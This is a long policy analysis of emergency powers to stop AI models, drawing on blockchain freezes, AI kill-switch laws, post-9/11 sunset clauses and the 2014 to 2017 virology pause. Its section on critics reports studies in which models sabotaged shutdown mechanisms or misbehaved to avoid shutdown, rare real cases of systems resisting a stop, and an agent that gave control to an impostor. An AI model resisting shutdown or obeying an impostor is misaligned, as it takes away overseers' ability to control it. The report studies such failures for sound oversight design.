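| Who decided | Cases | Typical time to contain the loss | Average success in containing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyholders | 38 | 30 minutes | 38% |
| Council | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54% |
| Community vote | 5 | Days to weeks | 88% |

The groups faced different problems, so the last column doesn't show that slower is better. Several of the votes decided what to do with money that someone else had already frozen. In May 2025, for example, thieves took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui network. The operators of the network's computers quickly froze $162 million of it, and a vote later approved its return with the support of 90.9% of the voting power. Keyholders dealt with most of the routine emergencies, where speed mattered most. The figures cover only nine councils and five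 votes, which is too few to show that either would have done better in the keyholders' place.

Narrow measures worked at least as well as broad ones. Those aimed at particular accounts or features were slightly faster and had an average success of 43.5%, compared with 40.4% for those that stopped an application or network. But narrow measures don't always stop a theft. In November 2025 the Sonic network froze a thief's accounts within two hours, but the thief had found a way to authorise transfers from another account, and 78.5% of the money was lost.

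### What each choice costs

Elem and Talmon also offer a formula for choosing who should hold an emergency power:

expected cost = S + Σ p × (T × D + B)

S is the standing cost of having the power to order a stop, even if nobody uses it. For example, people may pay less for a blockchain currency that someone can freeze. The sum covers each kind of emergency. For each kind, p is its probability, T is the time the decision-maker takes to contain it, D is the damage per minute, and B is the disruption that the stop itself causes.

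Elem and Talmon give no worked example, so the following numbers are invented. A country is choosing who may stop a hosted AI model. Each year there is a 10% chance of one emergency, and a stop would cause $200 million of disruption whoever ordered it. The power to order a stop also has a standing cost, which covers the risk that officials will abuse it and the business lost because customers fear they might. This cost is $60 million a year if one official can act alone, $20 million for a panel and $2 million for a vote of the legislature. The official takes 30 minutes to order a stop, the panel 75 minutes and the legislature three days.

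If the danger does $1 million of damage a minute, the panel's expected cost in millions of dollars is

20 + 0.1 × (75 × 1 + 200) = 47.5

The table repeats the calculation for each decision-maker and for a slower and a faster danger.

| Expected yearly cost | $10,000 of damage a minute | $1 million a minute | $20 million a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One official | $80 million | $83 million | **$140 million** |
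| Panel | $40 million | **$48 million** | $190 million |
| Legislature | **$26 million** | $454 million | $8,662 million |

Each option is best for a different rate of damage. The official is better than the panel only when the damage exceeds about $8.9 million a minute. Below that rate, saving 45 minutes does not justify the official's extra standing cost of $40 million a year.

The formula has a serious gap, because it assumes that people use the power only in real emergencies. Suppose that an official acting alone would raise a false alarm every two years and a panel every ten. If each false alarm costs $200 million, that adds $100 million a year to the official's cost and $20 million to the panel's. The panel then costs less even against the fastest danger, at $210 million a year compared with $240 million for the official. A country that expected fewer false alarms from its official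 would get a different answer.

The formula also treats disruption as a single shock that doesn't grow with time. That may be reasonable for a frozen exchange, but a hospital that loses an AI system for a week suffers more than one that loses it for an hour. Nobody has measured the standing cost, which Elem and Talmon adjust by the tone of online comments about past interventions. The average tone of the 271 comments they analysed was almost exactly neutral, and comments can't show how much value a power destroys. They concede that the formula is better for organising thinking than for producing precise estimates.

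The Sui case suggests dividing the power to order a stop between two bodies instead of choosing one. A small group that is always on call can order a short stop, and a slower body with more legitimacy can decide whether it continues. The first group has to judge only whether the danger is plausible, and the second has time to examine the evidence. This works only if the first stop ends automatically unless the second body confirms it.

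The power to order a stop should not expire too early. Managers of Balancer, a trading application, could pause each pool of money, but this power expired after a limited period. When thieves found a flaw in November 2025, the managers saved the pools they could still pause, but the power had expired for the older ones.

### What the law provides

Perez's second study examined forty laws, standards and company policies written specifically for AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something or to be able to stop it: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two South Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. Only three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, deal with a system in operation. The other four mostly require a company to suspend a service or withdraw a customer's licence.

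The ratio of seven in forty slightly understates how far the law provides for stops. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires a stop, and counting them as one would give seven in 28. Perez also leaves out general powers that governments can apply to AI, such as those in the export law used in June. But none of the seven specifies who may allow a system to return to service, or on what evidence.

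The table compares two laws in that group with the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the US Congress in July 2026.

| | EU AI Act | South Korea's emergency shutdown | AI Kill Switch Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Reason to think that a high-risk system endangers health, safety or rights, or a breach of the rules | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | A defined incident that has already happened |
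| **Decision-maker** | The business using the system must suspend its own use; national authorities can order a withdrawal | The head of any central government agency | The Secretary of Homeland Security |
| **Scope** | High-risk systems; the Commission can also have general-purpose models restricted or withdrawn | The technology or the service it provides | Models from developers above a size threshold; the order may slow, suspend or shut them down |
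| **Time limit** | No restart conditions | No restart conditions | No time limit or restart conditions |
| **Review** | The Commission decides whether a national order was justified | The recipient can refuse for good cause | Reconsideration within days, then a federal appeals court |

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but gives no public authority the right to press it. A national authority that finds a system breaking the rules must first give the company up to fifteen working days to correct or withdraw it. That protects companies from false alarms, but is far too slow for a danger that does its damage within hours. For faster action, the Act relies on the business that uses the system, but that business may know little about what is going wrong.

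In South Korea, an agency head can immediately demand an emergency shutdown, but the government can only recommend that companies build the means to carry one out. Because many officials hold this power, two agencies might issue conflicting demands, or each might wait for the other to act. A newer Korean law, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

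The American bill answers more of Perez's questions than either law does. It names one decision-maker and requires developers to maintain several ways to stop a model and to preserve the model and its records for investigators to examine. It also directs the Secretary to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and would get an answer within five days, but would have to obey the order in the meantime.

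The bill's main weakness is that the Secretary could act only after an incident. A laboratory test showing that a model could help someone make a biological weapon would not be enough, so the Secretary might be unable to act in a real emergency. The bill also sets no time limit on orders, so one issued in a panic could remain in force long after the danger had passed. It covers developers but not the cloud companies whose servers an agent may be using.

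Vietnam's simpler law, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. A government agency can also require a temporary suspension or a recall. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. Congress would impose the first stop itself, before any particular model had caused an emergency. Nobody would have to spot the danger in time, but the pause would also stop work on models that turned out to be safe.

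### Would a written power restrain governments or tempt them?

Klaassen and Frazier complain that lawmakers want AI kill switches without making clear who would use them, what they would shut off or when that would be justified. The criticism fits the June order and the Korean law well, but it applies less to the AI Kill Switch Act, which names the official and lists the measures. Even under that act, much would depend on how the official interpreted a "proportionate" response.

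*The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (Frazier, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that fear of an AI catastrophe will make emergency powers seem normal before any emergency occurs. The formula above treats that danger as a standing cost, and it may be large. But refusing to pass a law would not remove such powers. In June the government found one in export law, with no published standard of evidence and no expiry date. A narrow statute would restrain officials only if it prevented them from using that broader power instead, and supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act should be asked whether the Act would do so.

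Other critics doubt that the danger is real. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) objects that science fiction inspired the bill, which warns that AI systems can go rogue and resist human intervention. Perez's evidence on this is mixed. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, and some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. In a separate test based on ordinary situations, models misbehaved to avoid shutdown about 16% of the time. Among the 1,213 real incidents, Perez found only two where a system resisted being stopped.

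Resistance to being stopped is rare in the record so far, although the record mostly concerns systems that could not have resisted. A stop power is also useful against systems that don't resist, such as a hosted model that criminals are exploiting. The power doesn't have to depend on the model's cooperation, because an agent acts through ordinary software, and whoever controls that software can close the agent's accounts or cut its connections.

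A better objection is that enemies could use the switch. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software that could reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely. In a more recent case, an AI agent deleted its own files and gave control of its system to a stranger who had changed a display name to match its owner's. A switch that an impostor could use would be a new danger to every hospital that relied on the model. Companies therefore need a way to confirm that an order is genuine, and it must work without the system they are about to stop.

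Perez supports a new power but would limit it in ways that answer some of these critics. An agency could order cloud companies and other infrastructure providers to interrupt a specified activity when serious harm was imminent. The order would have to give reasons, spare other users as far as possible, state the conditions for restarting, and expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary. Affected companies would get a prompt review.

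### Rehearsing the decision

People with the authority to stop a system may not use that authority. Airline pilots must abandon a landing if their approach is unstable, but according to a Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites, they do so in only about 3% of such cases. At a DuPont chemical plant in Texas in 2014, control room staff blamed alarms on a familiar, minor fault, and a leak killed four workers.

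Practice and publicity may help. After the death on the escalator near Boston, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding passengers to use the emergency buttons. In July 2026 the same escalator trapped another person, and someone stopped it within about two minutes. A single case is weak evidence that the campaign worked, but the campaign was inexpensive.

Wasil and colleagues have urged governments to rehearse AI emergencies. Perez's proposals suggest that governments should first get every company whose cooperation a stop would need to sign up to a common plan, before the system goes into use. Without a plan, voluntary cooperation is fragile. When the Conficker computer worm spread in 2008, security companies and internet registries worked together to contain it, but a participant recalled that the group couldn't force anyone to do anything because they would have quit.

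Hospitals, banks and utilities should be able to provide a minimum service, such as sorting patients by urgency or authorising payments, without AI. The regulator needs a backup plan too, since it may be using the model it has to stop. Perez would also delay some of agents' actions, for example by holding large payments before they become final, so that a late stop can still prevent part of the harm.

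Elem and Talmon recommend publishing the criteria for intervention before anything goes wrong, so that the people who act and the people affected can judge the decision by the same standard. Blockchain companies have a standing hotline, SEAL 911, that connects attack victims with experienced responders. In May 2025 it helped the company Cork pause its remaining markets within about an hour, though the thief had already emptied another.

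A drill for an AI stop order should time each step separately: noticing the danger, reaching someone with authority, deciding, carrying out the order at each company, and confirming that the system has stopped. The decision may not be the slowest step. When thieves stole $625 million from the Ronin network in 2022, nobody noticed for six days, so a faster decision would have made no difference. Some drills should also be false alarms, with evidence that looks frightening but proves wrong when checked. Officials who practise only on scenarios that warrant a stop will learn to order one quickly, but not to recognise when one is unwarranted.

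## Time limits on emergency measures: lessons from counterterrorism

When officials order a stop that proves unwarranted, the harm depends partly on how long the stop lasts. An expiry date, or sunset, limits that harm because the measure lapses on a fixed day unless someone renews it. Some of the best evidence on how such dates work comes from measures that the United States and Britain adopted after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

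| Measure | Time limit | What renewal required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three American surveillance powers | Fixed dates, beginning with December 31, 2005 | A new law | Expired on March 15, 2020 |
| American authorisation to use military force | None | Nothing | Still in force |
| British detention of foreign terrorism suspects | 15 months, then up to a year at a time | A vote in both houses of Parliament | Ended in March 2005 |
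| American national emergency over the attacks | One year | A notice from the president | Renewed 25 times |

The two measures that needed a legislature's vote to continue have ended, and the two that could continue without one are still in force. But four cases are too few to establish a general rule, and the legislatures voted to renew both measures several times before they ended.

### Surveillance powers that needed a new law

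The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 expanded the government's powers to investigate terrorism. Congress set 16 of its sections to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) covers the remaining two sections and a related power from 2004. Section 215 let investigators obtain a court order for "any tangible thing" relevant to a terrorism or espionage case. The other section covered wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone, and the 2004 power covered "lone wolf" suspects with no known link to a terrorist group.

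These powers were due to expire ten times between 2005 and 2020. Seven times, Congress extended them without changes, sometimes for only weeks and once for four years. In March 2006 it renewed them but required investigators to give facts showing reasonable grounds to think that the records they wanted were relevant. It also required a senior FBI official to approve requests for library or medical records.

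The largest change came in 2015. Two years earlier, Edward Snowden had revealed that the National Security Agency was using Section 215 to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress had extended the section four times before the public knew about the bulk collection. A government oversight board then reported finding no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. Members of Congress could not agree on reforms in time, and the powers lapsed on June 1, 2015. A day later Congress restored them in a law that banned bulk collection.

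The powers finally lapsed more because of bad timing than because Congress decided they were unnecessary. The week before the March 15, 2020, deadline, the House passed a three-year extension with modest reforms, but the Senate did not pass the same bill, according to the digital rights group EFF. *House Departs Without Vote to Extend Expired F.B.I. Spy Tools* (Savage, 2020) describes how representatives approved pandemic relief on March 27 and went home without considering a Senate bill to revive the powers temporarily. That May, the Senate passed an amended version of the three-year extension, but President Trump threatened to veto it and the House dropped it. The Congressional Research Service (2024) still listed the powers as expired.

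Under a grandfather clause, the lapsed powers still apply to investigations that began before the expiry date and to possible offences that took place before it.

Surveillance under Section 702, a much more important law, can also continue after the law expires. Section 702 lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad, and officials say they draw on this material for over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing. In April 2026 Congress extended the law by ten days and then by six weeks. On June 12, after a failed House vote, it was about to lapse for the first time. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) explains that collection would continue anyway, because a court authorises it for a year at a time and that authorisation remains valid even if the law lapses. Companies that refused to cooperate would risk fines of $250,000 a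 day (Michigan Public, 2026).

A cushion like this makes a missed emergency less likely if legislators are deadlocked, but it also gives them much less reason to decide by the deadline.

### A war power with no deadline

Congress passed the authorisation to use military force on September 14, 2001, by 98 votes to 0 in the Senate and 420 to 1 in the House. It let the president use force against anyone he determined had planned, committed or aided the September 11 attacks, or had harboured those who did. It had no expiry date, so Congress never had to vote to renew it.

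Presidents have used the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force far from Afghanistan, including against Islamic State, which al-Qaeda had disowned. The authorization remained in force after the killing of Osama bin Laden in 2011 and the American withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021. In 2017 a House committee voted to add a repeal to a bill, to take effect eight months after enactment, but the House leadership removed it.

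City Journal's *The Emergency Presidency at Twenty-Five*, by the former federal judge Michael McConnell, credits President George W. Bush with asking Congress for this power instead of simply claiming it. But Congress's initial approval did not lead to a second vote. Ending the authorisation takes a new law, which the president can veto. Congress did not repeal the separate 2002 authorisation for the Iraq War until December 2025, fourteen years after American troops left at the end of that war.

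The United States still faces groups that grew out of al-Qaeda, so some of the reasons for the 2001 authorisation of military force may still hold. But because the authorisation has no expiry date, no president has had to persuade Congress that they do.

### British detention and the Belmarsh judgment

Britain could not deport some foreign terrorism suspects because they might be tortured in their home countries, and the government said it could not prosecute them either. In December 2001 Parliament allowed the Home Secretary to detain such people indefinitely without trial. This required the government to suspend part of its obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights, which permits suspension only in an emergency threatening the life of the nation, and only as far as the emergency strictly requires.

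The power would lapse after 15 months unless both houses of Parliament voted to continue it, and even if renewed it could not run beyond November 10, 2006. Parliament renewed it in March 2003 and again in March 2004, three months after an official review committee had called on the government to replace it urgently.

The government detained 16 people, several of them in London's Belmarsh prison. On December 16, 2004 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled in their favour by eight to one. Most of the judges accepted that there was an emergency, but not that it required the detentions. British citizens suspected of the same activities remained free, so the government evidently had other ways to deal with them. The government had called the detainees too dangerous to release in Britain, yet it allowed them to go free if they left for another country, and two did.

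The judgment did not free anyone, because British courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament. But the detention power was due to expire in March 2005, and after the ruling the government decided not to renew it again. On March 11, after a sitting of more than 30 hours, Parliament replaced detention with control orders, which imposed restrictions such as curfews on both citizens and foreigners. Parliament had to renew this power every year too, and did so until a milder system replaced it at the end of 2011.

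The court gave Parliament a strong reason to end detention, and Parliament had to decide within three months because the power was due to expire. Without the judgment, Parliament would probably have renewed the power for a third time.

### The emergency that presidents renew every year

Bush also declared a national emergency on September 14, 2001, which gave him wider authority to mobilise troops. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, such an emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a renewal notice in the 90 days before the anniversary. *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* (Zhang, 2026) reports that every president since Bush has renewed it. The notices give almost no reasons. *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Certain Terrorist Attacks* (Federal Register, 2025) says that the emergency must continue "because the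 terrorist threat continues", and the 2026 notice uses the same words about the threat.

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act to prevent emergencies from staying in force indefinitely. In the early 1970s, a Senate committee began studying an emergency that President Truman had declared in 1950 over "communist imperialism". According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025), the committee discovered that three more were still in force, including one over a postal strike.

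POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from a government watchdog group, lists the Act's original safeguards. Besides the yearly expiry, Congress could end an emergency without the president's signature and was supposed to consider doing so every six months. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not bypass the president in this way, so the president can now veto a resolution to end an emergency. In 2019 both houses voted twice to end President Trump's emergency at the southern border, and he vetoed both resolutions.

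Congress rarely held the six-monthly reviews. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of Congress or its committees meeting to discuss ending an emergency from 1980 until a resolution was introduced in 2005 or 2006. By February 2025, members had submitted 16 resolutions to end emergencies. One became law and ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, a month before President Biden had planned to end it.

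The yearly deadline therefore puts very little pressure on the president, who can renew the emergency by sending a short notice but would risk blame for the next attack by letting it lapse.

### Do expiry dates lead to repeal, revision or routine renewal?

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* records what happened to all 91 emergencies declared between 1979 and June 2026. Of the 56 declared before 2016, 24 were still in force more than ten years later. Presidents had revoked 29, three had lapsed because no president renewed them, and Congress had ended none.

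These numbers need careful interpretation, because some revocations only merged one emergency into another. Most of the emergencies support sanctions against foreign governments or groups, and there can be good reasons to keep those sanctions, so an emergency that has lasted 24 years may still serve its purpose.

Some individual histories do suggest that presidents renew emergencies out of habit. In 2003 President Bush declared an emergency to protect Iraqi assets, including a fund for rebuilding the country. Obama ended its main provisions in 2014 but left the emergency in place, and Trump renewed it in May 2026. One of the emergencies concerning Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018, because the previous renewal had come early and the next notice was late. The number of emergencies in force has also grown, from 30 in February 2019 (Aftergood, 2019, *National Emergencies, and More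 from CRS*) to about 50 by June 2026.

By contrast, Congress extended the surveillance powers unchanged at seven of their ten deadlines, revised them at two and let them expire at one. Legislators who wanted reforms had some bargaining power, because the powers would lapse unless both houses agreed to renew them. But they used it most effectively after Snowden had revealed how the government was using Section 215. Similarly, Britain's Parliament renewed detention in 2004 despite a critical review and changed course only after the court's ruling. A deadline seems to work best when opponents can block renewal and have strong new evidence.

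Even a required renewal vote can become routine. Britain's Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days of the Birmingham pub bombings in 1974, renewed or re-enacted it for about 25 years, and then replaced it with a permanent law.

None of this shows how long the same measures would have lasted without expiry dates. Legislatures tend to put expiry dates on the powers that worry them most, so these powers are hard to compare with those that have none. An expiry date can also help a bad measure pass, because doubtful legislators may support something they think is temporary.

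### Ackerman's rising majorities

In *The Emergency Constitution*, the constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman (2004) proposed making emergency powers progressively harder to renew. He was mainly concerned with the power to detain terrorism suspects without the usual evidence. He argued that terrorists could kill huge numbers of people but could not overthrow an established democracy, so the greater danger was that a government would make its emergency powers permanent.

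| Stage of the emergency | Approval needed |
|---|---|
| First week, or two weeks if the legislature is not sitting | The executive alone |
| Next two to three months | A simple majority of the legislature |
| Next two months | 60% |
| Next two months | 70% |
| Every two months after that | 80% |

The low voting requirement at the start allows a fast response. After about seven months, 21 of 100 senators could end the emergency. Ackerman expects this to restrain the executive from the beginning, since a president who abuses the powers will soon lose the votes needed to keep them. The rule also lets cautious politicians vote for the emergency when people are frightened, then oppose it a few months later without looking weak on terrorism.

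Ackerman thought there would be enough opponents to make this work. At the 80% stage, 88 of the 435 House members would be enough to end an emergency, and in the Congress that passed the PATRIOT Act, 115 had voted with the American Civil Liberties Union on at least 80% of the issues it scored. More recently, Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026) reports that the House voted 261 to 111, or 70.2%, for the April 2026 extension of Section 702. That vote would have narrowly passed at the 70% stage and failed at the next.

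Israel shows why Ackerman did not want to rely on simple majorities to limit emergencies. An emergency declaration there can last no longer than a year, but parliament can renew it by a simple majority as often as it likes, and the country has been under a state of emergency since it was founded.

Strong initial support is not much of a safeguard either. The 2001 authorisation of force would easily have passed an 80% test. Chachko and Linos, in *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*, want courts to require broad cross-party agreement before accepting the most far-reaching emergency measures. But they acknowledge that fear can produce such agreement, which is partly why they would keep time limits.

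The U.S. House of Representatives' *Article One Act*, a bill introduced in 2026, would end a national emergency after 30 days unless Congress passed a resolution approving it. Presidents could no longer extend an emergency with a yearly notice.

### Objections to the proposal

In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, Tribe and Gudridge (2004) object to a special set of rules for emergencies. They scorn talk of "leaving the Constitution behind" until the danger has passed, and want the ordinary constitution to apply in a crisis as it does at other times. A separate emergency regime could make detention without evidence look legitimate, and officials might then use it for lesser threats.

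Ackerman grants that officials might do this, but replies that ordinary law has protected people badly. Courts tend to defer to the government in a crisis and regret it afterwards. In 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from their homes. President Ford formally rescinded the order behind it in 1976, and Congress compensated the victims in 1988, by which time many had died. *This Is Not a War*, Ackerman's reply to critics, again warns of permanent damage to fundamental rights.

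The Belmarsh case gives some support to both sides. A court applying ordinary human rights law ruled against the government, but by then some of the detainees had been in prison for three years.

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, in *Terror in the Balance* (2007), doubt that emergency powers usually become permanent. They point out that American civil liberties recovered after past wars, and they think legislators and judges know too little to second-guess the executive in a crisis. Ackerman answers that wars end but terrorism may not. Of the four measures above, two ended and two did not, so they don't settle the matter. Ackerman's distinction would also apply to AI. A stop imposed because of a specific flaw has an obvious end once the provider repairs it, but a stop based on a general fear of capable models has no obvious end.

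Vermeule made a sharper objection in *Self-Defeating Proposals* (2006), arguing that the voting rule is unnecessary unless politicians are as frightened or manipulative as Ackerman supposes, in which case they will ignore or change it. This would be hard to answer if politicians always behaved the same way, but legislators can adopt a rule in a calm year and find it embarrassing to repeal in a frightening one. Ackerman's favourite precedent is the dictatorship of the Roman Republic, an emergency office limited to six months. Rome appointed about ninety dictators over three hundred years, and none exceeded the limit. Vermeule could reply that Sulla and Julius Caesar later revived the office without the time limit.

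Rising majorities also let a small minority end a measure while the danger is still real. With an 80% requirement, a company under a stop order would need to persuade only 21 senators. That may be a reasonable risk for a measure that imprisons people without evidence, but it is harder to justify for one that keeps a dangerous function switched off and does little harm. Legislatures are also too slow to vote on a stop order every few days. Ackerman's rule would work best as a check on AI orders that have already lasted for months, with a panel or court handling earlier renewals.

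### Capping the loss from false alarms

An authority can use an expiry date to decide in advance how much its mistakes may cost. Suppose that stopping a model completely costs c a day. A mistaken order that covers a share s of the model's use and lasts T days then costs c × s × T. If the authority expects N false alarms a year,

expected yearly cost of false alarms = N × c × s × T

where T is the number of days until the order expires. This is an upper limit, since officials may notice a mistake and lift the order sooner.

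A hypothetical country has two false alarms a year and loses $20 million for each day that an AI model is fully shut down. If each false alarm shuts the model down for 19 days, roughly as long as Anthropic's Fable 5 was offline in June 2026, the cost is 2 × 20 × 1 × 19, or $760 million a year. If each order instead covers a tenth of the model's use and expires after three days, the cost is 2 × 20 × 0.1 × 3, or $12 million a year. The narrower scope cuts the cost by a factor of ten, and the shorter limit cuts it by a further factor of about six.

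The authority can also set the time limit by deciding how much it will accept in losses from false alarms. If it accepts $100 million a year, a full stop must expire after two and a half days, while an order that covers a tenth of the model's use can last 25 days.

The formula assumes that every day and every part of the model's use costs the same. An order covering a tenth of the use will cost much more than a tenth of what a full order costs if that tenth includes the hospitals. Officials may also raise more false alarms when each one costs less. At $6 million each, it would take more than 126 false alarms a year for the short, narrow orders to cost as much as the long, broad ones.

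Easy renewal is a more serious problem. If officials renew mistaken orders nine times out of ten, a three-day limit produces an average stop of 3 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 30 days. The yearly cost rises from $12 million to $120 million.

### When a real emergency outlasts the limit

A short limit is dangerous if the order lapses before anyone has dealt with a real threat. Suppose the same country has a real emergency once every five years. Each lasts 19 days, and every day without an order does $50 million more harm than the order would. The table compares six designs for an order that covers a tenth of the model's use. In the last two designs, the reviewers make the wrong decision one time in ten.

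| Time limit and review | False alarms, per year | Unprotected days in real emergencies, per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 days | $76 million | $0 | $76 million |
| 3 days, no renewal possible | $12 million | $160 million | $172 million |
| 3 days, renewed correctly but two days late | $12 million | $20 million | $32 million |
| 3 days, renewed correctly and on time | $12 million | $0 | $12 million |
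| 3 days, then fallible review every 3 days | $13 million | $44 million | $57 million |
| 3 days, then one fallible review for the other 16 days | $18 million | $16 million | $34 million |

A three-day limit without renewal is the worst choice, because it leaves people unprotected for 16 days of each real emergency. Allowing renewal prevents most of that loss, even if the decision comes two days late. But each review is another chance to end a necessary order by mistake, so when reviewers are fallible, a short first period followed by a longer second one works better than a new decision every three days. Ackerman's timetable follows this pattern, with a week or two for the executive and then two or three months.

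To avoid a gap, officials should have to submit their case for renewal before the order expires, and the reviewing body must be available to decide. Germany's constitution addresses a similar problem with a small joint committee that can act if parliament can't assemble. The time limit should also apply to each order and leave the underlying power in place. Otherwise the authority could end up like Balancer's managers, whose power to pause their older pools had expired before thieves attacked.

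The reviewers should ask for evidence gathered since the order began, not just a claim that the threat continues. In the earlier example of three test signals, a single positive test meant a 1.8% chance that a model was dangerous, which was above the 0.8% threshold for acting. Suppose a three-day investigation would confirm 90% of real dangers and no false ones. If it confirms the danger, the reviewers should renew the order. If it confirms nothing, the chance falls to about 0.2%, which is below the threshold, and the order should lapse.

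An investigation that finds nothing is weak evidence if the provider withheld its records or if the necessary test takes a month. In either case, the reviewers should be able to narrow the order as far as they safely can, then extend it for long enough to finish the work. They should also record what is missing and when they expect to have it, so that the same gap can't justify the next renewal. The AI Kill Switch Act would require no such review, because it sets no time limit on an order.

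## When and how to restart: research pauses in virology and at OpenAI

An expiry date forces officials to decide again by a certain day, and restart conditions specify what evidence they should look for when they do. Without such conditions, a stop tends to drag on, because whoever lifts it can expect blame if something then goes wrong, while the people who lose out from another month's delay may never know what they missed. Opponents can also always ask for one more study, because nobody has defined "safe enough". In January 2012, for example, 39 influenza researchers agreed to a 60-day halt to experiments that made bird flu spread more easily between mammals. They set no conditions for restarting, and the halt lasted a year.

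A stop without conditions for restarting can also end for reasons that have little to do with safety, such as a change of minister or a rival's new product. The June 2026 order against Anthropic applied until further notice, and the terms for restoring Fable 5 emerged only from later negotiations. Restarting too early can cause the emergency that the stop was meant to prevent.

### The virology funding pause, 2014 to 2017

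Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin ran the experiments that led to the 2012 halt. Both had altered bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom.

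On October 17, 2014, the White House announced that the government would fund no new projects in certain kinds of "gain-of-function" research. The pause covered projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. The government asked researchers who already had funding to pause voluntarily.

The pause covered work that made a virus more harmful in any mammal, so it included some research that had little to do with pandemics. MERS had by then killed about 300 people, and Ralph Baric's laboratory at the University of North Carolina wanted to test drugs and vaccines against it in mice. Ordinary mice do not fall ill with MERS, so the laboratory was adapting the virus to them. The pause applied because adaptation makes the virus more harmful to mice, even though it does not generally make a virus more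 dangerous to people.

Agencies could exempt research urgently needed for public health or national security. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, began letting MERS projects resume in December 2014. Its director, Francis Collins, said three years later that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that the NIH had exempted ten of them, five on MERS and five on influenza. These exemptions suggest that officials could have avoided much of the disruption by first checking the pause's wording against their own list of grants, although the wording wasn't necessarily wrong in all ten cases, since some of the projects may have been risky but urgent.

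The pause was to last until the government had finished a review and adopted a new policy. No laboratory could meet that condition by making its work safer. The review took 19 months. A consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, compared the risks of different experiments in a report of more than a thousand pages, but lacked the data on human error needed to estimate how likely a pandemic was. In May 2016 the government's biosecurity advisers concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies needed extra oversight, namely those likely to produce a virus that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent.

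Ending the pause took another 19 months. The White House published guidance in January 2017 allowing agencies to resume funding once they had adopted a matching review process. The health department did so on December 19. Half of the pause therefore came after the advisers had reported, during a change of administration, when the remaining work was mostly administrative.

Under the new process, a panel in the health department reviewed risky projects before the NIH could fund them. It approved work by Kawaoka and Fouchier in 2018, but the public learned of this only in February 2019, from the magazine Science, and the department kept the reviews confidential. Congress's auditors complained in 2023 that the department had never explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant in its rule for referring projects, so some projects that needed review might not get it.

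### Was the pause too broad or too narrow?

Researchers who objected had a strong case on MERS. In January 2020 Baric's group published a test of the antiviral drug remdesivir in mice infected with an adapted MERS virus, and within months doctors were giving the drug to COVID-19 patients. The exemption had allowed this kind of work to continue. The case for the ferret experiments is weaker. Their supporters say knowing which mutations help bird flu spread makes dangerous strains easier to recognise in the wild, but the same mutations can have different effects in different strains.

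Critics of the experiments thought the pause covered too little. It applied only to the three viruses it named, and it did not apply to privately funded laboratories. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, has long argued for legally binding oversight that includes private work.

The two camps' estimates of the danger differed by a factor of at least three million. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that each year of such work in one laboratory carried between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier's estimate was less than once in 33 billion years. A restart condition that set a maximum probability would have been useless, since each side would have applied its own estimate. Conditions that an inspector can check, such as respirators, training and a record of near misses, are less ambitious but would at least have given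 the laboratories something to work towards.

In 2016 the NIH decided that the pause did not cover bat coronavirus research that the American nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance was funding in Wuhan, but it required the researchers to stop and report at once if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. This condition depended on the researchers to report a result that would halt their own project, and officials learned too little to enforce it. In 2021 the NIH told Congress that one altered virus had made mice sicker and that EcoHealth had not reported this right away. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the result in 2018. According to the NIH, the viruses in the study were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have given rise to it.

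### The order of May 2025

The White House issued a broader policy in 2024 that took effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered agencies to replace it within 120 days. He also ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries with weak oversight, and suspended it elsewhere at least until the new policy was ready.

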